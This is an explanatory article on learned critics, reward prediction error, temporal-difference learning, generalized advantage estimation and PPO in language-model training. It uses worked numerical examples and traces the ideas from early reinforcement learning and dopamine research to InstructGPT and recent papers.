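# Learned critics and reward prediction error in language-model training

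## What does a critic predict?

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, a critic is a learned model that predicts how much reward is still to come. Developers use critics when they train large language models to solve problems or follow instructions. Partway through an answer, the critic predicts the reward to expect, on average, once the answer is finished. The reward prediction error is the actual reward minus this prediction, so it is positive if the answer did better than expected and negative if it did worse. The method predates language models by decades. Researchers developed it using programs that played checkers and balanced poles, and neuroscientists later used it to explain recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys.

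A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software draws one, appends it and repeats. In reinforcement learning, any such rule for choosing the next move is called a policy, or an actor. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a loop in which the policy generates answers, an evaluator assesses them, and an update changes the policy based on the assessment. For mathematics, the evaluator is often a short program that compares the final answer with a known one, and for code it is a suite of tests. For open-ended requests, it may be a reward model, a network trained to score answers, typically from human preferences.

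The evaluator usually gives one number for the whole answer, after the last token. A solution can run to thousands of tokens, and a reward of 0 does not show whether it went wrong at token 40 or token 4,000. This is called the temporal credit assignment problem. In *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, Barto (1995) presents the critic as one way to approach it. The critic learns to provide immediate feedback at each moment, based on a prediction of later reward.

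### Value, and two ways to estimate it

The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The value of a state is the average reward that the current policy would earn if it carried on from there:

V(s) = E[ R | s, π ]

Here s is the state, π is the policy, R is the final reward, and E is the average over every continuation the policy might produce, weighted by how likely each one is. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the value is the model's chance of getting the problem right from this point. The general definition adds up all future rewards and shrinks distant ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. When the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, as in the case Besta and colleagues work through, the sum equals R.

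Nobody can compute this average exactly, because there are too many possible continuations to list. One way to estimate it is to have the model finish the same half-written answer 100 times, score each result, and take the mean. This Monte Carlo estimate needs no extra model and is right on average, but it is slow and somewhat noisy. If 30 of the 100 continuations succeed, the estimate is 0.30 with a standard error of about 0.05. Repeating this at every token of every training answer would take too much computation.

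The critic, which engineers also call a value model, is a substitute for repeated sampling that takes less compute. It is usually another network with the architecture of a language model, except that it outputs a number at each position instead of a next token. One pass over a finished answer gives a predicted value at every position, but the prediction can be wrong in ways that more sampling would not fix. Hardly any half-written solution recurs word for word, so the critic has to generalise from similar ones.

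### Four kinds of feedback on one unfinished solution

In an invented example, the prompt asks for the sum of all whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. So far the model has written, correctly, that the multiples of 3 add up to 1,683 and the multiples of 5 to 1,050. The multiples of 15 are counted in both, so the solution still has to subtract their sum, 315, to get the correct answer, 2,418. A model that just adds the two figures will write 2,733.

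A reward model scores finished answers, so it does not apply yet. If given the fragment, it would still return a score, but it would treat the fragment as a complete answer. That score would presumably be low, because the fragment never gives a total.

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps. It should rate the two sums highly because both are correct. Besta and colleagues note that these scores provide more information than a single score at the end, but the models are difficult to train and cost more to run.

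The critic instead estimates how often this particular model, continuing from here, will end up with 2,418. If the model tends to miss the overlap, the critic should output something like 0.30, even if every step so far is correct. The value can also be high after a wrong step. Suppose the model had written 1,053 instead of 1,050. That step deserves a low score, but the value stays high if the model usually rechecks its sums and catches such slips.

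A written critic is a language model that produces comments. On the example, it might write that both sums are right but that the multiples of 15 appear twice. The best-known is CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues built at OpenAI to help people review code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It takes a question and an answer, quotes passages of the answer and describes what is wrong with each. On code with naturally occurring errors, human raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, though the model sometimes described bugs that did not exist. CriticGPT has little in common with a value model except the name "critic". It is itself a policy, which the researchers rewarded for good critiques using the same kind of training as for ChatGPT.

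In practice, process reward models and critics overlap more than these definitions suggest. If a developer labels each step by sampling continuations from a model and recording how often they succeed, a process reward model trained on those labels learns to predict the step's value for the model that wrote the continuations.

### The same text has a different value for a different model

Suppose a weak model finishes the divisibility problem correctly in 30 of 100 attempts from the point above, and a strong model does so in 95. The text up to that point has a value of 0.30 for the weak model and 0.95 for the strong one. Both values are equally right, even though the text, and any fair judgement of its correctness, is the same in both cases.

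A solution could start from the fact that the qualifying numbers follow a pattern that repeats every 15. This is a good start for a model that can handle the bookkeeping. If a weaker model might get lost in it, the same opening lowers the value, even though it is true and elegant, because a slower, more routine method would have suited that model better.

Barto asks how anyone can predict a reward that depends on what the learner will do next. He answers that situations recur or resemble earlier ones, that the prediction averages over the possible futures, and that the policy stays fixed while the critic learns. He concedes that the last assumption is only a convenience, since the purpose of training is to change the policy.

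Developers normally freeze the reward model while training a language model, so that the policy has a stable target, but they cannot freeze the critic. As the policy improves, it finishes the same half-written answers better, and the critic's earlier predictions become too low. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for training a language model together with a critic, therefore updates the critic after each batch of answers.

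The critic predicts the evaluator's reward, whether or not that reward is a good measure of success. If a faulty answer key lists 2,733 as correct, an accurate critic will predict high reward for solutions that fail to account for the overlap.

### Prediction errors, at the end and along the way

The reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward predicted. If the weak model in the example succeeds, the error is 1 − 0.30 = +0.70, and if it fails, the error is −0.30. The error is larger for success because success was less expected. For the strong model, the same two outcomes give +0.05 and −0.95. When the critic's value is exactly right, the errors cancel over many attempts. For the weak model, 30 successes at +0.70 balance 70 failures at −0.30.

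The critic's prediction can also change during an attempt, and each change is informative before the outcome is known. The temporal-difference (TD) error for a single step is any reward received on that step, plus the new predicted value, minus the old one. Here is one successful attempt by the weak model, again with invented numbers and with several tokens grouped into each step.

| Point reached | Predicted value | TD error on arriving there |
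|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.25 | – |
| Both sums written | 0.30 | +0.05 |
| Notes that multiples of 15 appear twice | 0.90 | +0.60 |
| Works out 315 | 0.97 | +0.07 |
| Answers 2,418 and receives reward 1 | – | +0.03 |

The TD errors add up to 0.75, which is the final reward minus the first prediction. This always holds when γ is 1, because every intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once. The step-by-step errors divide this total over the answer, with most of it at the sentence about the overlap. This makes a critic useful for training on long answers, but only if the predictions in the middle column are accurate.

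### From checkers to dopamine

The idea of learning from changes in prediction goes back at least to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of one board position by comparing it with its evaluation of the next. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) developed this idea into a general theory and gave it its name. Sutton's example is a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast chance of rain is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday and compares each forecast with the weather. A temporal-difference learner raises its forecast for conditions like Monday's on Tuesday, before Saturday's weather is known.

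A guess can teach a learner more than the actual outcome. Sutton illustrates this with a board game in which long experience shows that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. A player reaches a position nobody has seen before, moves from it into the bad one, and happens to win. A learner that uses only the outcome would rate the new position as good. A temporal-difference learner compares it with the position that followed and sensibly rates it as bad. A muddled proof that reaches the right number by luck is a similar case. Sutton proved that the method converges to correct predictions in special cases, but a large neural network processing prose is well outside them.

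Learning one prediction from a later prediction is called bootstrapping, and some authors use the word "critic" only when it is involved. *Being Actor-Critic*, a set of lecture slides, quotes the 2018 edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook, which does not call a value function a critic if it serves only as a baseline, a number to subtract from the reward. Sutton and Barto make this distinction because bootstrapping makes the result depend on how good the value estimates are. Writers on language models generally call any learned value predictor a critic.

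The pairing of an actor with a critic took shape in 1983, when Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson built a system that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track, possibly long after the push that caused the failure. One component chose the pushes, and another, the "adaptive critic element", learned from the failures to judge each moment as it came. *Looking Back on the Actor-Critic Architecture* is their later retrospective on the project. In his 1995 account, Barto divides the critic into a fixed part, which issues the basic reward, and an adaptive part, which predicts it. In language-model training, the fixed part corresponds to the evaluator, and only the adaptive part is still called the critic.

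By then the same mathematics had appeared in neuroscience. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) drew on recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning to touch a lever when a light came on, for a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of these neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days the burst came when the light went on, and the juice produced no response. If the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

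All this fits the TD error, which Schultz and colleagues write as

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

where r(t) is the reward at time t and V is the predicted value. Unexpected juice is reward with no prediction to subtract, so δ is positive. Once the monkey has learned what the light means, the light raises the predicted value without any reward yet, and δ is positive there instead. When the expected juice arrives, reward and prediction cancel. When it fails to arrive, only the subtraction is left, and δ is negative. The match was striking, though not universal: each kind of response appeared in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons.

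In 2026 neuroscientists broadly accept that many dopamine neurons behave this way, but disagree about whether reward prediction error is the right account of what dopamine does. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) rank the core finding among the most replicated in the field, yet they expect the temporal-difference (TD) framework to be greatly improved or dropped, partly because dopamine also drives learning where there is no reward. New evidence is mixed. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Mesa (2026) reports on a mouse circuit that approximately computes the TD error. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* describes mice whose learning rate rises in proportion to the time between rewards, contrary to the usual assumption that more pairings of cue and reward in a given period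 mean more learning.

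## How does a prediction error change the model?

Consider another invented attempt at the divisibility problem, by a model that solves it about half the time. The model writes both sums correctly, adds them to get 2,733 without removing the overlap, checks its work, finds no arithmetic error and answers 2,733. The evaluator gives a reward of 0. For simplicity, the example treats each of the model's four steps as a single choice, although a real model makes one choice per token.

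| Step | Predicted value before | Predicted value after | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Writes both sums | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 2. Adds them to get 2,733 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 3. Goes back to check | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 4. Answers 2,733, reward 0 | 0.3 | – | −0.3 |

The TD errors add up to −0.5, the final reward minus the first prediction. Training uses these errors to change the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its token probabilities.

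### The policy gradient

Write θ for the parameters and p_θ(y) for the probability that the model produces the answer y. Training should increase the average reward:

J(θ) = Σ_y p_θ(y) R(y)

The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. The reward of a given answer does not depend on θ, so

∇J(θ) = Σ_y R(y) ∇p_θ(y)

Like the value, this sum has too many terms to compute directly. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard solution. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, so p ∇log p can replace ∇p:

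∇J(θ) = Σ_y p_θ(y) R(y) ∇log p_θ(y) = E[ R ∇log p_θ(y) ]

This is an average over answers that the model itself produces, so a few hundred sampled answers give an estimate of it. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, which makes its logarithm a sum:

∇J(θ) = E[ R Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

Here a_t is the token that the model chose in state s_t. This expression is the policy gradient, and in 1992 Ronald Williams based a training method called REINFORCE on it. The method samples an answer, scores it, and moves the parameters in the direction that makes the answer's tokens more likely, with a small step scaled by the reward. It never differentiates the reward, so the evaluator can be anything that returns a number.

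REINFORCE's updates are correct on average, but it uses attempts inefficiently. In the example, the reward is 0, so the failed attempt doesn't change the model. If the model had found the overlap when checking at step 3 and then answered 2,418, the update would have given all four steps the same positive weight, including the careless addition at step 2.

### Subtracting a baseline

The remedy is to multiply each token's gradient by R − b(s_t) instead of R. The baseline b can be any number that depends on the text so far but not on the token the model is about to choose. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. To see why, fix a state s and average the baseline's contribution over the possible tokens:

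Σ_a π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The first equality uses the logarithm rule again. The last holds because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general version, in which b may depend on the whole history before the choice.

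The average update stays the same, but the individual updates change. Suppose that a model with both sums on the page has two options, each with probability 0.5. It can subtract the overlap, which always leads to a reward of 1, or leave it in, which always leads to 0. Suppose also that the model has a single parameter, the gap between the scores it gives the two options. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 for subtracting the overlap and −0.5 for leaving it in.

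| Baseline | Update if the model subtracts | Update if it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | +0.50 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 (the true value) | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0.9 (a wrong value) | +0.05 | +0.45 | +0.25 |

With the true value as the baseline, every sample gives the same update, whether it succeeds or fails. With a baseline of 0.9, the updates scatter around the same average. *SocialRL* (2026), which concerns training models for social dialogue, gives a general formula for the variance that a wrong critic adds when used as the baseline. The formula multiplies the squared size of the log-probability gradient by the critic's squared error, averages the product, and sums over the steps. Here that comes to 0.5² × 0.4² = 0.04, the square of the 0.2 by which each update in the last row misses the average. The true value is not always the best baseline, and Schulman and colleagues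 claim only that it gives "almost the lowest possible variance".

When the baseline is the true value, R − V(s_t) is on average equal to the advantage of the chosen token:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the average reward after choosing token a in state s and then following the current policy. A positive advantage means the token does better than the policy's average from that point. The baseline can come from a critic or, for example, from the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), existing actor-critic methods for language models use the critic only to reduce variance. In some other areas of reinforcement learning, the policy learns directly from the critic's ratings of possible actions.

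### From TD errors to advantages

If the critic serves only as a baseline, each step in the example receives the final reward minus the prediction just before it: −0.5, −0.6, −0.2 and −0.3. Step 1 gets −0.5 even though both sums are correct, because of what the model did afterwards. This evens out as other attempts that begin the same way succeed, but it may take a lot of attempts.

The TD error avoids most of this noise by using the critic to estimate future reward as well as for the comparison. For step 2 it is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and nothing that happens after step 2 affects it. With an exact critic, a language model's TD error equals the advantage with no noise, because the next state is just the old text plus the chosen token. In robotics, the two are equal only on average, because the same push can lead to different positions.

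An intermediate option is to follow the answer for k steps and then use the critic's prediction for the rest. For step 2, one step gives 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, two steps give 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, and following the answer to the end gives 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced under that name in the 2015 paper, is a weighted average of all these estimates. A setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights shrink. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for answers of finite length, in which the last estimate receives the remaining weight. With λ = 0.5, the weights for step 2 are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, giving −0.425.

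The average simplifies to a sum of TD errors:

Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

δ_t is the TD error at step t, and the hat marks an estimate. Software computes the estimates backwards from the end of the answer, using Â_t = δ_t + γλ Â_{t+1}. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the estimates are −0.3 for step 4, 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05 for step 3, −0.4 − 0.025 = −0.425 for step 2, and 0.1 − 0.2125 = −0.1125 for step 1.

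| Step | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Writes both sums | −0.5 | −0.1125 | +0.1 |
| 2. Adds them to get 2,733 | −0.6 | −0.425 | −0.4 |
| 3. Goes back to check | −0.2 | −0.05 | +0.1 |
| 4. Answers 2,733 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

All three settings of λ make the addition at step 2 less likely, but they use different evidence. At λ = 1, the advantage of −0.6 is the difference between the outcome and the prediction before the step, so it includes the effect of failing to spot the overlap during the check. Step 2's advantage is also close to step 1's at this setting. At λ = 0, step 2 is the only one of the first three steps with a negative advantage, but the −0.4 depends entirely on two of the critic's predictions.

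Suppose instead that the model had found the overlap in the last step and earned a reward of 1. The advantage of step 2 would then be +0.4 at λ = 1 and −0.175 at λ = 0.5, and it would still be −0.4 at λ = 0. These differ because the actual reward has a weight of λ², which is 1, 0.25 and 0 respectively. For λ between 0 and 1, the weight shrinks with every further step before the end, which causes problems on long answers.

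*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives λ = 0.95 and γ = 1 as the usual settings for language models. The formula multiplies the two, but they have different effects. A γ below 1 distorts the update even when the critic is perfect, because it discounts late rewards, while a λ below 1 distorts it only when the critic is wrong. Many systems also penalize each token slightly for straying from the original model, and GAE counts this penalty as part of the reward for that step.

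### PPO's clipped objective

The policy gradient is an average over answers from the current model, so strictly a batch of answers can be used for only one update. Generating a new batch for each update takes a lot of compute. Wei and colleagues estimate that generating answers took about 80% of the GPU time when they trained command-line agents without a critic. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO to get several updates from each batch in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

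PPO keeps track of how far the model has moved since it wrote the answer, using the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one:

r_t(θ) = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

This r_t is a probability ratio, not a reward (the two share a symbol in most of the literature). Before the first update it equals 1, and the gradient of r_t(θ) Â_t is then exactly Â_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t), the ordinary policy-gradient term. For later updates, PPO maximises

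L_CLIP(θ) = E[ min( r_t(θ) Â_t, clip(r_t(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t ) ]

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose step 2 had a probability of 0.5 when the model wrote the answer, and its advantage at λ = 0.5 is −0.425. The updates lower the probability. When it reaches 0.4, the ratio is 0.8. Below that, the objective stays flat at 0.8 × −0.425 = −0.34, so this sample contributes no gradient. If updates from other answers had instead raised the probability to 0.65, the ratio would be 1.3, the unclipped term −0.5525 and the clipped term −0.51. The objective uses the smaller of the two, the unclipped term, whose gradient still lowers the probability. Clipping therefore removes the gradient once the probability has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours, but keeps it when the probability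 has moved the other way. For a positive advantage, the gradient is zero when the ratio is above 1.2 but not when it is below 0.8.

The sign of the advantage determines which limit applies, and the sign can depend on the critic. At λ = 1, step 1 has an advantage of −0.5, so its correct sums become less likely, down to a ratio of 0.8. At λ = 0, its advantage is +0.1, so the same sums become more likely, up to a ratio of 1.2.

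Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty on large changes, the average was −0.39, mostly because training on one task ended far below the random policy. Lian (2025) points out in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* that clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further but does not hold it inside the range, and updates from other tokens can push it out. Clipping also allows smaller absolute increases for less likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping takes effect, while one at 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012.

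### One error, two networks

The critic learns by regression. Its loss is the squared difference between its prediction and a target:

L_V(φ) = E[ (V_φ(s_t) − V̂_t)² ]

φ stands for the critic's parameters. Squared error suits the purpose because the number that minimises it is the average, and the value is an average.

In the usual implementation, as Shen and colleagues set it out, the target is the old prediction plus the estimated advantage: V̂_t = V_old(s_t) + Â_t. Both networks therefore move in proportion to the same number. Leaving out constant factors, the first update is

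- for the policy: Â_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)
- for the critic: Â_t ∇V_φ(s_t)

At step 2 with λ = 0.5, the number is −0.425, so the policy becomes less likely to add the two figures straight after writing them. The critic lowers its prediction for the state in which both sums have been written, from 0.6 towards 0.175. If the same failure happens again, the error is smaller because the prediction is already lower, and both networks change less.

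| State | Old prediction | Target, λ = 1 | Target, λ = 0.5 | Target, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3875 | 0.6 |
| After step 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.2 |
| After step 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| After step 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0, each target is the next prediction, so the critic raises its estimate for the prompt even though the attempt failed. At λ = 1, the target for every state is the final reward. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) shows that the loss on one answer is then the squared gap between the average prediction and the reward, plus the variance of the predictions within the answer. In the example these are 0.16 and 0.025. The variance term penalises the fall from 0.6 to 0.2 at step 2, even though that fall is the most useful information the critic provides. The critic can learn that the two states differ only by comparison with other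 answers, some of which succeed.

A bootstrapped target can make the critic look better than it is. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, measured how much of the targets' variation their critic explained. At λ = 0.99, this share quickly approached 100%, but policy training remained unstable. The targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, so the critic could easily match them even if those predictions were wrong.

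In many systems, the two errors are no longer exactly equal. Yuan and colleagues suggest λ = 0.95 for the policy and λ = 1 for the critic, so that the critic learns from actual rewards. Schulman and colleagues tried both kinds of target for the critic in their 2015 robot experiments and noticed no difference. *Start Classifying* (2026) replaces the squared error with a classification loss.

Another common change is to normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. If the example were the whole batch, the average at λ = 0.5 would be about −0.22, and subtracting it would make the advantages of steps 1 and 3 positive. Qi and colleagues object to such sign changes. They also object to the division, because it magnifies small leftover errors when the policy is already close to its best.

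The order of the updates matters too. If the critic learned perfectly from the failed attempt first, it would predict 0 at every point, all four TD errors would be 0, and the policy would learn nothing. For this reason, Schulman and colleagues update the policy first in the 2015 paper. PPO implementations typically compute the advantages before either network changes and hold them fixed while reusing the batch. When the two networks share parameters, the 2017 paper combines their objectives into one, L_CLIP − c₁L_V + c₂S, where c₁ and c₂ set the balance and S is a bonus for varied token choices.

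### When a wrong critic adds noise, and when it adds bias

Noise scatters individual updates around the right average, while bias shifts the average. Suppose the critic wrongly predicts a value of 0.2 after the addition in step 2. The true value is 0.6, because this model usually catches the overlap when it checks its work. The critic correctly predicted 0.6 before the step, so the step does no harm and its true advantage is 0.

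At λ = 1, the critic's prediction after step 2 does not affect the advantage of step 2. The advantage is 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 in 60% of attempts and −0.6 in the other 40%, which averages to the correct value of 0. At λ = 0, the estimate is −0.4 whatever the outcome, so training steadily discourages a harmless step. At λ = 0.5, the estimate averages −0.2, assuming that the critic's other predictions are right.

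Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, derive the general rule. Let e(s) be the critic's prediction minus the true value. With γ = 1, the average error in the estimated advantage is the average of

−e(s_t) + (1 − λ) [ e(s_{t+1}) + λ e(s_{t+2}) + λ² e(s_{t+3}) + … ]

The first term is the error in the prediction before the step. It is the same whichever token the model chooses, so by the baseline proof it has no effect on the average update, at any λ. The other terms are errors in predictions after the step, which stand in for future rewards. These errors can depend on the token chosen, so they generally do not cancel out of the average update. Each of these later terms is multiplied by 1 − λ, so they vanish when λ = 1.

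The size of the critic's error therefore matters less than how the error varies between the available choices. If the critic's estimate were 0.4 too low after every possible second step, the error would cancel like any other baseline. The error does harm in the example because the estimate is too low after the addition but accurate after the alternatives.

In Su and colleagues' analysis, the worst-case bias for an answer of H steps is proportional to the critic's largest error times 1 − λ^(H−1). That factor is 0.875 for four steps at λ = 0.5, and above 0.99 for 100 steps at the customary λ of 0.95.

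The guarantee at λ = 1 holds only if the answers come from the current policy and the critic is fixed before they are sampled. PPO violates the first condition when it reuses a batch, and clipping adds another distortion. In a two-step test problem, Su and colleagues confirmed that the bias from the critic disappeared at λ = 1, while the errors from reuse and clipping remained.

Developers can reduce noise by generating more answers, but this does not reduce bias. Wei and colleagues write the expected squared error of an update from B answers as the squared bias plus V/B, where V here is the variance from a single answer. In the example, the advantage of step 2 at λ = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.49 for one attempt. Averaging over 10,000 attempts reduces this to 0.005, but the error at λ = 0 is still −0.4.

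They also measured the trade-off on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using about two million trial runs to establish the true gradient. On average, estimates that used the critic's predictions in place of future rewards always pointed further from the true direction than estimates without a critic, but they were less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. Estimates that gave more weight to the critic's predictions lost more directional accuracy as training went on.

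A little bias can still be a worthwhile tradeoff. In the 2015 robot experiments, λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and λ = 0 performed poorly. On two simulated control tasks, Wei and colleagues found almost no difference between λ = 1 and a setting that gave the actual reward at least half the weight.

Language-model training can be more sensitive to its settings. Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should score nearly 100% on them. With a version of PPO that limits absolute changes in probability, training was stable at λ = 1 and unstable at λ = 0.99. With PPO's original clipping rule, training collapsed even at λ = 1. The critic serves only as a baseline at that setting, so its bias cannot have been the only problem.

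## What jobs have critics been given in language models?

PPO uses a critic's predictions to scale the updates to a policy, but developers have also used those predictions in other ways. Suppose a model working on the divisibility problem has just written both sums. Here are three invented candidates for its next token.

| Next token | Probability | Value if chosen |
|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.6 | 0.2 |
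| "giving" | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| "but" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

"So" and "giving" usually lead straight to the wrong total, while "but" usually leads to a remark about the overlap. The value before the choice is the weighted average, 0.27. A developer can use 0.27 as a baseline, train the model directly on the values in the last column, or use those values to steer what the model writes without changing the model itself.

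### A baseline for human preferences

The best-known historical case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built by training GPT-3 to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and trained each to imitate answers written by contractors. They then trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of different answers. Finally, they ran PPO on about 31,000 prompts from customers, using the reward model to score the answers.

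The critic used the prompt and the answer so far to predict the reward model's score minus the remaining penalties for diverging from the imitation-trained model.

Ouyang and colleagues initialised the critic with a copy of the reward model, which had the same architecture. The copy already reflected the contractors' preferences, but it had been trained only on finished answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* lists this initialisation among the causes of biased value estimates in later work on long answers.

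The critic had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models with 175 billion parameters might predict rankings better, but their training was less stable, which made them worse starting points for a critic. A reward model and a critic of that size would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models led to equally strong policies.

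Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. These figures measure the whole procedure, including the imitation stage and the reward model, so they don't isolate the critic's contribution.

Newer systems have kept the critic in this role and tried to make it more efficient. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes AsyPPO, which replaces one large critic with several small ones, each trained on different prompts. When the small critics' predictions suggest that an advantage carries little information, AsyPPO leaves it out of the update. This cuts the system's overhead by more than 20%. T-PPO computes advantages from unfinished answers, so training doesn't have to wait for the longest ones, and runs up to 2.5 times as fast. Another method, RRL, also uses the value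 model to pick out promising unfinished answers from early in training, which the policy later resumes.

### Learning from every candidate token

With a baseline, the policy still learns only from the tokens it tries. A language model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the model writes "so" and fails. At λ = 1 the advantage is 0 − 0.27 = −0.27, and the update lowers the score of "so" and raises the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities. The token "giving" is three times as probable as "but", so its score rises three times as much, although "giving" is just as bad as "so".

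If the critic predicts a value for each candidate, the update can use all of them at once:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t Σ_a Q(s_t, a) ∇π_θ(a | s_t) ]

The inner sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, whether or not the model chose it. In the example, the two rules give the following changes to the scores, before they are multiplied by the step size.

| Next token | Baseline, after "so" fails | Sum over all candidates |
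|---|---|---|
| "so" | −0.108 | −0.042 |
| "giving" | +0.081 | −0.021 |
| "but" | +0.027 | +0.063 |

When the critic is exact, both rules give the same update on average, but the second rule's update doesn't depend on what the model happens to sample. The second rule also relies far more on the critic. If the critic wrongly rated "giving" at 0.9, the second rule would raise the score of "giving" by 0.126, regardless of what happened when the model used it.

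Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, trained small recurrent networks with a critic before the architecture of today's language models existed. Their critic was a separate network that received the correct answer as well as the tokens written so far. It could use the correct answer because it was needed only during training, when that answer was available. For each candidate token, the critic predicted Q, with the score of the finished output as the reward.

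The critic learned from one-step bootstrapped targets, and training was fragile. Its predictions for tokens that the policy rarely chose could be far too high, so Bahdanau and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the predictions for all candidates towards their average. They also computed the targets with a slowly changing copy of the critic. Training failed completely when the copy changed as fast as the critic. An alternative without the copy produced smaller TD errors, but its values were unreliable for training the policy.

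They also tried the same critic as a plain baseline, so this is an unusually direct comparison of the two jobs. The first test was to restore text in which some characters had been replaced with random ones, and the other tests were translation. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and higher scores are better.

| Test | Imitation only | Critic as baseline | Sum over candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
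| Spelling, 30 characters, half replaced (error rate, %) | 40.87 | 37.6 | 37.0 |
| German–English, first encoder (BLEU) | 19.33 | 22.24 | 21.66 |
| German–English, second encoder (BLEU) | 25.82 | 27.42 | 27.27 |
| English–French (BLEU) | 29.33 | 29.83 | 30.85 |

In the English–French test, both critic methods also kept an imitation term in the training objective. All the translation figures are for a model that outputs the most likely token at each step.

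The critic helped in both roles. Using it as a baseline worked slightly better on German–English (about 153,000 sentence pairs), while the sum over candidates worked better on English–French (more than 12 million). Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the baseline method's noisier updates reduced overfitting on the small dataset. That seems plausible, since the sum over candidates fitted the training data much better, but the experiments differ in more than dataset size.

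### Passing gradients through the critic

In robotics, a critic can train a policy even more directly. If an action is a continuous quantity, such as the force of a push, calculus shows how to change it slightly to raise the critic's prediction, and the policy can be adjusted in that direction. Soft actor-critic is a widely used algorithm that does this. In June 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* called this approach unexplored for language models. One reason it gives is that passing gradients through a critic the size of a language model takes a lot of computing resources. Another is that existing versions for discrete choices assume a small number of actions, while a language model has a vocabulary of 32,000 to 150,000 tokens.

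*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, October 2026) avoids the second obstacle by using ELF, a language model that refines all positions of its answer together instead of writing from left to right. ELF starts with random noise at every position and typically refines it over 64 steps. Each position holds a list of real numbers, called an embedding, until the last step turns the embeddings into tokens.

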